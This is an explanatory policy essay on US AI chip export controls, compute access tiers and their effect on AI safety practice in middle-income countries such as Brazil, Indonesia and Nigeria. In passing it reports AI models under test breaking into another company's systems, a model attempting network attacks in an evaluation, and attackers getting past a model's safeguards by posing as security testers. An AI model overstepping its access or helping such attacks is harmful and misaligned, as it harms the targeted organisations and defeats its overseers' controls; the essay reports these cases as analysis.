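# How export controls and compute access tiers shape AI safety practice in middle-income countries

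## How chip export controls reach middle-income countries

Export controls on AI chips are rules that decide who abroad may buy the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States introduced its controls in October 2022 to keep the best chips out of China and has revised them every year since. Because almost every advanced AI chip falls under US law, the rules also affect what other countries can build. In November 2026 they began to cover two of the largest middle-income countries by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, requires an export licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, a list that does not include Nigeria. An export licence is the government's permission to ship a controlled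 item to a named buyer or country.

The bureau's stated reason is that the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means moving controlled chips, or their use, to a buyer the licence would not have allowed. The bureau is mostly concerned about Chinese buyers. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or a US parent need no licence under this provision if certain reports are filed. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, so Nigeria's position could change. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), linked the timing to President Trump's trip to meet Xi Jinping and to pressure on the Commerce Secretary to tighten controls. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule never explains why Brazil is listed with four Southeast Asian hubs, and suggests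 that the most likely reason is a project under construction in the port of Pecém.

Diversion risk has little to do with how a country regulates AI. On the stated criterion, Brazil could pass a very strict AI safety law and stay on the list, while Nigeria is off the list without having shown anything about safety. The list does not follow income either. The World Bank's July 2025 classification, which is based on national income per person, places Brazil and Indonesia in the upper-middle-income group and Nigeria in the lower-middle-income group. Singapore, which faces the same licence requirement as Brazil, is a high-income country. It is unclear whether rules written to limit diversion spread AI safety practice in middle-income countries, undercut it, or leave it unchanged.

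### What counts as an advanced AI chip

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers, and running the model means multiplying inputs by them. Both mainly repeat one small calculation, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, a huge number of times. Ordinary processors do a few of these calculations at once, while AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), do many thousands. Data centres link large numbers of these chips to work as a single machine.

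US rules rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add calculations per second, summed over all its processing units. The formula doubles this figure because manufacturers count one multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length puts the speeds on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

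The Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, makes a convenient example. NVIDIA lists its 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips over zeros, and the rule counts performance without it, which halves the number to about 989. Since data sheets already count each multiply-and-add as two operations, the 2 in the formula is taken care of:

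989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The rule's main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. The rule also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, the ratio of TPP to chip area, is high enough.

These measures came in partly because the first ones were easy to design around. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia responded to the October 2022 controls by making versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The October 2023 rule controlled those chips too, but exempted chips that score below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The exemption covers ordinary laptops and most gaming cards, and it matters for downloadable models.

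### Why a few firms and states control the supply

Designing these chips, manufacturing them and building the factory equipment are separate businesses, each with very few leading firms. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. The United States has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align controls on chipmaking equipment, so China's factories have trouble producing competitive chips in volume.

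In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire estimated that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would supply only about 5 percent as much computing power as its American counterpart, Nvidia, in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive had put the company's 2025 output at four to five million AI chips. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000, twice the highest figure reported for its production plans. He argues for keeping the controls, so he has a stake in the comparison, but his assumptions favour Huawei. A buyer in São Paulo or Lagos who cannot get American chips therefore has no alternative supplier of similar size. Huawei's chips also carry legal risk, because the US government issued guidance in May 2025 that using its Ascend AI chips would violate US export controls.

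The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to a chip even when a Taiwanese factory ships it straight to Brazil. The rule covers certain goods that foreign companies make and ship from abroad, because they were made with US technology, software or equipment. *Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, traces the rule to 1959. In 2020 the United States used it against any firm making chips for Huawei with American tools, and in October 2022 extended it to advanced computing. Hardly anyone can make a leading AI chip without American tools, so the rule reaches nearly all such chips. *Out of Control* argues that the rule's growth is increasingly hard to reconcile with international and US law, but suggests that few companies are likely to challenge it successfully.

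The November 2026 rule keeps this worldwide reach (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Under the rule, a licence may be needed to export a chip from the United States, to "reexport" it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a country. An Indonesian company that wants to sell its used H100s to another Indonesian company may therefore need a US licence.

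### Where the computing power is

Two countries control about 90 percent of frontier computing power, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that in 2025 the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had about 15 percent, which left about a tenth for all other countries, rich and poor.

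Counting locations understates how concentrated computing power is. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing) in 39 countries, only 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 GPU-equipped regions and the rest of the world had 52, so the two countries held about half of the sites but, according to the other figures, about nine-tenths of the computing power. The count predates much of the current building boom and is probably too low by now. It still shows that most middle-income countries have either a modest local facility or access to someone else's chips over a network.

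### Buying chips, renting them and using models

A government that controls only chip sales leaves other routes to AI open, because people can also rent computing power and copy models. US rules now affect chip sales, computing rentals and, less consistently, the models themselves.

Sales are the oldest and simplest target of chip export controls. The licence applies to the shipment of a physical object from a seller to a destination.

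Rental, or remote access, means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, as cloud customers do. For years this was a large gap in the controls. McGuire noted in December 2025 that Chinese companies could rent the same American chips they were forbidden to own. The November 2026 rule requires a licence once a data centre supplies companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

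Whether a model can be withdrawn depends on how it is supplied. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers, which hold the weights, so the developer can cut off access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily switched the models off for everybody.

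Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once the parameters are public, there is no further sale to license and no server to switch off. Gomes stresses that users do not depend on a provider to keep using the model, and that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on consumer hardware. The 2023 rule often exempts this hardware. A student in Lagos can run a small open-weight model on a decent laptop, unaffected by the chip rules or the remote-access rule.

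Chip export controls still affect the use of the biggest open-weight models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold the model. A Brazilian university that wants to run the model on site still needs someone to sell it controlled hardware. However, 18 H100s are far below the 12 million TPP threshold, and any cloud company that already has the chips can offer the model to local customers.

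The US government has tried to control model weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, placed controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models but not open ones. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the category for weights.

### Five parts of safety practice

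"AI safety" can mean many different things in policy documents, so it helps to compare countries on five specific features, each of which a country may have fully, partly or not at all.

- Legal duties on the companies that develop or deploy AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities and classifies it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra obligations.
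- A public body able to test models. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability. In a simulated company network it completed the full attack once in ten attempts, where the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.
- Safeguards on the models in use, meaning training or filtering that makes a model refuse or limit harmful requests. A refusal to help break into a network is a typical one. Kimi K3's safeguards failed here: they did not stop it from attempting the attacks in that assessment.
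- Incident reporting. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations, and in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.
- Security of chips and model weights against theft and smuggling. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips with falsified shipping papers.

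The examples come from the United States, Britain and the EU, and the model tested was Chinese. Middle-income countries have some of these things in some form, but a country with more chips does not necessarily have more of them.

### Safety and supply security

Chip security is the item on that list where export controls and AI safety most obviously meet, and the terms are easy to confuse. AI safety concerns harm from a model's behaviour or misuse, while supply security concerns chips or computing power reaching a rival. The aims partly overlap, since part of the justification for the November 2026 rule is the danger that foreign militaries and intelligence services will use AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, all of which a safety researcher would recognise as misuse. But the rule mostly sorts customers by where they or their parent companies are headquartered.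 The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) does the same, and confirms that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is located.

Export controls and AI safety share much of their vocabulary. In October 2024 the US government opened its "validated end user" programme to foreign data centres, allowing companies to get advance clearance to receive controlled chips in return for security and reporting commitments. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country had to give assurances that the technology would be "safe and secure". *Export License Exception Expanded*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports the Bureau of Industry and Security's hope that the programme would support "responsible use" of AI. The standards it describes concern physical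 security and cybersecurity at the data centre.

The word "testing" in a chip export rule can refer to checks on hardware rather than on the safety of AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, requires an independent third-party laboratory to check the chip's speed and memory before export. It also requires know-your-customer checks, in which the operator of the chips screens remote users to keep out unauthorised parties. An applicant could meet all of these conditions and still run a model that never refuses a harmful request.

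The newest documents use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", as an executive order now requires. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, is about ordinary AI chips and servers. It credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which fits the rule's purpose. The rule may have other purposes too. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*, a review of 2025 and early 2026, describes the growing use of export controls as a general tool of foreign policy.

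### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 2023 | The controls extend to Macau | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | A new rule adopts TPP and performance density and adds more countries | Bureau of Industry and Security |
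| October 2024 | The validated end user programme opens to foreign data centres | Export Compliance Daily |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out three tiers of countries and a control on closed model weights | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
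| August 2025 | The US government approves sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China for a 15 percent share of proceeds | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2025 | The administration announces that it will allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China | McGuire |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces presumed denial for H200-class exports to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
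| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that foreign units of Chinese companies need licences | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to seek licences for foreign access to its two most advanced models | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers remote access, adds Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |

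## Arguments that access conditions spread safety practice or undercut it

The chip rules are mainly about China, so any effect on AI safety practice in Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria is a side effect. Researchers disagree about whether the rules spread safety practice or undercut it. Some see control over chips as a rare chance to spread safety rules through conditional access, which means supplying chips, computing time or models only to buyers who accept stated duties. Others expect restrictions to push users towards suppliers with less oversight. There is also a decent case that chip rules hardly matter, because safety law has other causes.

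### Safety duties as the price of chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty restricts its members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under the proposed agreement, a country could import large quantities of the newest AI chips only if it complied with the safeguards of a similar agency for AI. Those safeguards would build on national rules for frontier AI (the largest and most capable models), such as risk assessments before training and independent tests before release.

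The proposal depends on four premises:

- Frontier AI needs huge numbers of the newest chips and will go on needing them.
- A few firms in the United States and allied countries control the supply. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.
- Buyers cannot escape by stockpiling, because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.
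- Governments want the chips more than they want to avoid regulating.

If all of this is true, a government that refuses to regulate frontier AI falls behind in it, and most governments will therefore regulate.

The premises about supply look solid for now. Huawei is far behind Nvidia, and stockpiled chips lose their value. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a four-year-old chip has less than a quarter of the performance of a new one.

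Demand is more of a problem. Belfield expects frontier regulation to concern five to ten very large companies and wants to exclude most small-scale computing. Nobody in Nigeria is about to train a frontier model, so the government could easily pass the required law, but it would have almost nothing to regulate. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a broader version in which member countries would apply safety standards to frontier models deployed, as well as developed, on their territory, so a model sold in São Paulo would have to meet them.

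O'Keefe would also compensate poorer members, for example with cash, computing capacity or subsidised access to models. This seems sensible, because chip denial is a blunt penalty. As O'Keefe admits, AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and China may offer technological aid with fewer conditions.

Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed an earlier form of the idea, in which an international body certifies how well a country oversees AI and other countries can withhold specialised hardware from those without a certificate. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* describes a further penalty, a ban on importing goods that contain AI from uncertified countries. The ban would affect an Indonesian manufacturer even if it never bought a controlled chip, and the manufacturer could not avoid it by switching to an open-weight model.

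The United States might prefer to use its leverage for something other than safety practice. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, list what Washington could ask for in return for chips, including tariff cuts, military spending, divestment from China and looser regulation of US technology companies. Looser regulation could mean weaker AI law in the buyer's country, the opposite of what Belfield wants. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also doubt that the State and Commerce Departments have enough staff to negotiate dozens of separate deals.

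Buyers accept conditions when they get enough in return. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates, a high-income country, accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for a framework for a very large AI campus. The AI Diffusion Rule included similar conditions. CSIS counted 19 requirements for companies in the most trusted category, including staff vetting, reports on chip installations and protection of model weights. Conditions like these could improve the security of chips and weights in a middle-income country, but they would do little for the other four parts of safety practice.

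Belfield concedes that denying chips encourages smuggling, looks unfair to the countries it shuts out and may antagonise China. Belfield answered the smuggling concern in 2024 by arguing that diversion was fairly small, but the Commerce Department evidently takes the problem more seriously now.

### Cloud companies as supervisors

A country can get some safety practice without passing a law if its companies rent computing power from a provider that already has rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies should secure their infrastructure, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing and act against violations. This would help middle-income countries only if customers there rent mostly from US companies and those companies apply much the same usage rules and monitoring everywhere, so that a start-up in Lagos, for example, gets safeguards that Nigerian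 law never required.

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers got past the safeguards on the company's model by presenting their work as defensive security testing. Anthropic could still detect them because they were sending their requests to its own service. Nobody could have done that if the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines.

Cloud supervision could even cover the biggest open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips for serving Kimi K3, well above the 18 H100s needed just to hold it. Most users will therefore go through a hosting company, which can log requests and limit their number.

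However, the hosting company does not have to be American. *Beyond Training* (2026) assesses twenty ways to govern models while they are running and finds that a single country's regulator could use sixteen of them on cooperative firms. A determined user can still move the work to another country. *Governing Through the Cloud* also treats international agreement as essential and privacy as a serious difficulty. The arrangement also builds very little local capacity. If a US company monitors Nigerian customers, no Nigerian public body learns how to test a model or receives an incident report.

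### Restriction and displacement

Gomes argues that restriction can leave a country with less oversight than it had before. People who lose a supervised service still want AI. They can turn to smuggled chips, providers outside Western regulation or open-weight models on their own hardware, all of which are harder to audit than a large cloud platform. Unless somebody offers them a supervised alternative, the risk moves to where fewer people can see it. This shift of users from a restricted supplier to one with fewer conditions or less oversight is called displacement.

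The paper is mainly about proposals to restrict open-weight models, and uses chip controls as evidence. Chip controls don't stop people from downloading the models, so displaced users have an obvious alternative.

Gomes compares three policies: restriction alone, restriction with monitored and subsidised access, and openness with safeguards in the hardware. Most of the evidence concerns restriction alone, and the best of it is about smuggling. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled $160 million worth of chips. CSIS's figures imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, which would make that roughly 6,400 chips, less than 0.2 percent of Nvidia's 2025 output. Investigators only count what they catch, so the true total is certainly higher. But buyers in China faced a near-total ban, while companies in Brazil or Nigeria can still get chips legally and so have much less reason to smuggle.

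The paper also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using public AI tools against the rules. People clearly get around bans. But an employer's ban is very different from an export control, and the employees may well be using a mainstream American chatbot with its safeguards intact. The growth of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site with more than two million models by 2025, is even weaker evidence, because people also download models in countries with no restrictions. A proper test would compare a restricted country with a similar unrestricted one, before and after the rule.

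Gomes expects monitored and subsidised cloud access to keep more users where auditors can see them, although people set on avoiding oversight would still leave. This is plausible, but the paper gives no data for it. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommends that the US government support useful AI applications abroad, but its aim is to make other countries feel less need for frontier computing of their own. Neither source shows how large a subsidy would have to be, or how many users it would keep.

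Gomes prefers a policy of letting model weights circulate and building the safeguards into chips. One design, FlexHEG, adds a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor that checks what the chip is doing. Its first rules would require signed records of large training runs, limits on copying the most capable models, and regular check-ins with a licensing authority.

Parts of this already work on a small scale. In one experiment that Gomes cites, a small DeepSeek model ran inside a protected area of an Intel processor at about 26 tokens (word fragments) a second. But such protection exists mostly on ordinary processors, and GPUs were on average 12 times faster. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want hardware limits so that governments could pause dangerous training, but they concede in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that not all the mechanisms are ready to deploy.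 Older chips without these mechanisms would also stay in use for years.

A bigger problem is that the proposed rules miss the danger Gomes stresses most. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can remove a model's safeguards with so little computing power that it would fall below any sensible threshold for recording large training runs. Controls built into chips also have a political drawback. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that they would give rival countries one more reason to develop their own computing industry.

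Gomes does not claim that restrictions always backfire, and suggests looser export rules for manufacturers whose chips have certified safety features. That would also make access conditional, but the chip would have to qualify instead of the country.

### Access that can disappear

Displacement requires an actual restriction, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of one gives governments, including friendly ones, good reason to keep open-weight models as a hedge. They claim that advanced AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. The United States can withdraw a closed model within days, as it showed in June 2026, and no promise not to do so is fully credible. A stored copy of an open-weight model will keep working whatever the US government decides.

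Their best evidence is satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and that alone led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Few middle-income countries could afford anything similar, but hedging against the loss of AI access is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running open-weight models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting a model to national languages would cost single-digit millions. If the analogy is wrong, it probably understates how many countries will hedge.

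Hedging does not necessarily change which models people use. A ministry can store the weights of Kimi K3 and still use an American model every day, so its staff encounter the same safeguards as before. The hedge is also less secure than it looks, since China could stop releasing its best models and the US government has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese ones.

The effect on safety practice is mixed even if countries do hedge. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise them to pay for independent testing of models, which would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A government that took all of this advice would have models whose safeguards anyone can remove, but also a public body able to test them. The US government could reduce the incentive to hedge by publishing its criteria for restrictions, consulting in advance and exempting allies.

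Analysts made similar predictions about the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS thought that countries in the rule's middle tier might use open-source models as an "escape hatch". Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that countries such as Brazil and India would look for non-American chips and closer technology ties with China. The government never enforced the rule, so these predictions remain untested.

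### A buyer's choice, with invented numbers

Much of this disagreement is about how good the alternatives are. A buyer should accept conditions if:

value of access − cost of compliance > value of the best alternative − cost of running it

Suppose an Indonesian hospital group is choosing between hosting an open-weight model itself and using an American model that comes with audits and incident reports. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

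| Situation | American model, after compliance | Open-weight model, after running costs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 − 20 = 80 | 70 − 15 = 55 | Accept conditions |
| A better open-weight model appears | 100 − 20 = 80 | 90 − 15 = 75 | Accept conditions |
| The better model also becomes cheaper to host | 100 − 20 = 80 | 90 − 5 = 85 | Refuse |
| Hosting stays at 15, but there is a 10 percent chance of losing the American model for the year | 90 − 20 = 70 | 90 − 15 = 75 | Refuse |
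| Hosting costs 5, there is no risk of losing access, and the buyer gets a subsidy of 10 | 100 − 20 + 10 = 90 | 90 − 5 = 85 | Accept conditions |

Initially, the hospital group prefers the American model by 25, so the seller could more than double the cost of compliance without losing the sale. The better open-weight model cuts this margin to 5, and cheaper hosting then leads the group to refuse the American model, although that model and its conditions have not changed. A fall in hosting costs from 15 to 5 is modest by recent standards. Gomes cites figures showing that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years.

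Buyers have more reason to accept US conditions on chips than on models, because the alternatives to US chips are much worse. Export controls help keep those alternatives behind, but they affect models more slowly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a chip shortage may delay a Chinese laboratory's next model, but the laboratory can still release the ones it has finished. The United States therefore has the most leverage over hardware, where its conditions mainly concern security, and the least over the choice of model, which determines what safeguards people get. A buyer can purchase licensed Nvidia chips, meet every security condition and still run Kimi K3 on them.

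### Domestic politics and foreign legal models

A legislature, unlike a chip buyer, may write an AI law without considering chips at all. Sceptics argue that AI laws come from domestic politics, existing regulators and foreign statutes that anyone can copy, none of which depends on chip supply. If so, changing the chip rules will not strengthen or weaken safety law much.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this view in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, though they were not testing it. They read the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya. The legal concept of "general-purpose AI" comes from the EU's AI Act. Four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and duties to report incidents mostly use channels that other laws had already set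 up. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers, and neither country is on the November 2026 chip list.

EU law can also affect foreign companies directly, without any control over chips. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that the AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if their systems' results affect people inside it. People call the spread of EU rules through such pressure the "Brussels effect", but it is unclear how strong it will be for AI. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that companies can cheaply give European customers full safety documentation and everyone else the minimum, because the underlying model is the same. Others reply that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes safety measures in the model itself, which would be costly to vary by country.

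The survey cannot rule out an effect of chip rules. It did not measure chip access, it left out Indonesia and Malaysia, and it stopped in July 2026, before the latest US rule. It also excluded national security measures, which would probably include any rules a government had adopted to satisfy the US government.

Schwab and colleagues also found that only 22 percent of the provisions were binding, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to evaluate their models. In most of these places, then, people's safeguards depend heavily on which models they use. Access rules can affect which models those are without changing any laws, so the sceptical view is more convincing about legislation than about safeguards.

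### Predictions

Some of the arguments make overlapping predictions. For example, displacement and revocability both predict more use of open-weight models where a restriction applies, but only revocability also predicts it in unrestricted countries. National law is the best evidence for distinguishing conditional access from domestic politics, because only conditional access predicts that safety duties will follow chip deals. In the table, "access rules" means the texts of export rules, licences and cloud requirements.

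| Argument | Access rules | Model use | Test results | National law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional access | Buyers must accept duties on model testing, safeguards or incident reporting | Buyers stay with suppliers that set conditions | Models from these suppliers refuse more harmful requests than the alternatives | New safety duties follow chip deals |
| Cloud supervision | Providers must identify and monitor their customers | Most use goes through US cloud companies | Hosted models keep their safeguards in every country | Little change |
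| Displacement | Limits on access come without a subsidised alternative | Use of open-weight and unapproved tools rises where restrictions apply | The models people switch to have weaker safeguards | Duties exist, but regulators cannot see much of the use |
| Revocability | The government can withdraw access at short notice | Open-weight use rises after a withdrawal, even in unrestricted countries | Fallback models have safeguards that users can remove | Governments fund local computing and model testing, and require fallback suppliers |
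| Domestic politics | The wording makes little difference | Price, quality and language decide | Safeguards do not vary with a country's chip access | Laws follow the EU model and existing regulators, whatever happens to chip rules |

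## What chip export rules ask of the buyer

US export rules can make a licence conditional on almost anything, including model tests, safeguards or incident reports, so any safety practices the United States required in return for chips would be set out there. The most demanding rule so far, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, had 19 guidelines for companies that wanted large numbers of chips. The guidelines were mostly about keeping chips and model weights away from China, and the US government never enforced them. The November 2026 rule distinguishes between buyers mainly by where they are headquartered.

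### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but relaxed this requirement for some countries and companies. This created three compute access tiers, each a group of countries facing the same limits on buying or renting advanced chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put 18 US partners in the top tier: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European countries. Companies from these places could buy chips without a licence if they first signed a certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier, and not to rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. The bureau would normally refuse applications from the bottom tier, which consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and all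 remaining countries were in the middle tier.

No middle-income country was in the top tier. The bureau's two criteria for membership were that the government had taken measures to prevent diversion and that local firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A middle-income country could in principle meet both, but passing an AI safety law would not have helped it much. Poland was in the middle tier even though it has to apply the same EU AI Act as Germany, which was in the top tier. Singapore was also in the middle tier, although it had set up an AI safety institute in 2024.

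### What the caps meant in chips

The rule capped the chips that each middle-tier country could import under ordinary licences between 2025 and 2027. It set the cap in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the conversion is simple:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The same division gives the other limits that mattered to buyers in these countries.

| Limit | TPP | H100s, approximately |
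|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gives security assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One national validated end user in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
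| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The limits look arbitrary in TPP but convert to almost exactly round numbers of H100s, so officials probably chose the number of chips first. Since the caps limit total computing power, a buyer could get only half as many chips if each were twice as powerful.

The bureau would have approved most applications until the national allowance ran out, and refused them after that. Each applicant needed a firm purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year, which made it hard to reserve part of the allowance for a data centre that might never open. But the rule had no method for dividing the allowance among a country's buyers, so the companies that ordered first could have used it up.

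The cap was the same for every middle-tier country, whatever its population. Indonesia, with roughly 285 million people, would have had one H100 for every 5,700 people, and Malta about one for every 11. CSIS's figures imply a price of about $25,000 per chip, so 50,000 H100s would cost $1.25 billion. Nigerian buyers seem unlikely to have spent that much on chips by 2027, whereas a single large data-centre project in Brazil or Malaysia could have.

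A government could double its country's cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with US national security interests. This would have been a natural place for the bureau to ask middle-income countries for AI safety laws or testing bodies. The list of countries that had given assurances was empty when the rule came out.

### Small orders

Most buyers in middle-income countries would never have come near the national cap, because the rule let each buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. At $25,000 each, those chips would cost more than $42 million. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for each copy of Kimi K3, so a university could have imported enough in one year for 26 copies. These orders apparently would not have counted towards the national cap either, since the bureau planned to count only chips it had licensed.

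The buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to prohibited users or use them for prohibited purposes, and that the order would not take it over the annual limit. It also had to tell the bureau if it reached that limit, but it did not have to meet any security standards. The seller had to send the certificate to the bureau within 30 days of shipping, and give notice before any shipment of more than about 200 H100s.

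The exemption covered only direct sales from an exporter to the final owner, and excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country. So a university in Lagos that bought its servers from a local reseller would have needed a licence for even a few H100s.

### Universal and national validated end users

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become validated end users if they accepted the 19 guidelines. The rule split the existing validated end user programme for data centres into universal and national versions.

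Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the United States or another top-tier country. One authorisation let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the bottom tier, although they had to notify the bureau 180 days before shipping chips to a new site. They could keep no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A US company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in Brazil, more than all Brazilian buyers together could have imported under ordinary licences.

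A Brazilian company could not get universal status however good its security was. It could apply for national status, which covered a single country and had a limit that rose from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Chips bought under this status did not count towards the national cap. The bureau set the limits so that such a company's clusters would stay about a year behind those needed to train the most advanced models.

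National applicants also had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the country. One method the bureau suggested was to measure "ping times", the delay before a machine answers a signal from a secure server nearby. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a machine that replies within a few milliseconds cannot be on another continent.

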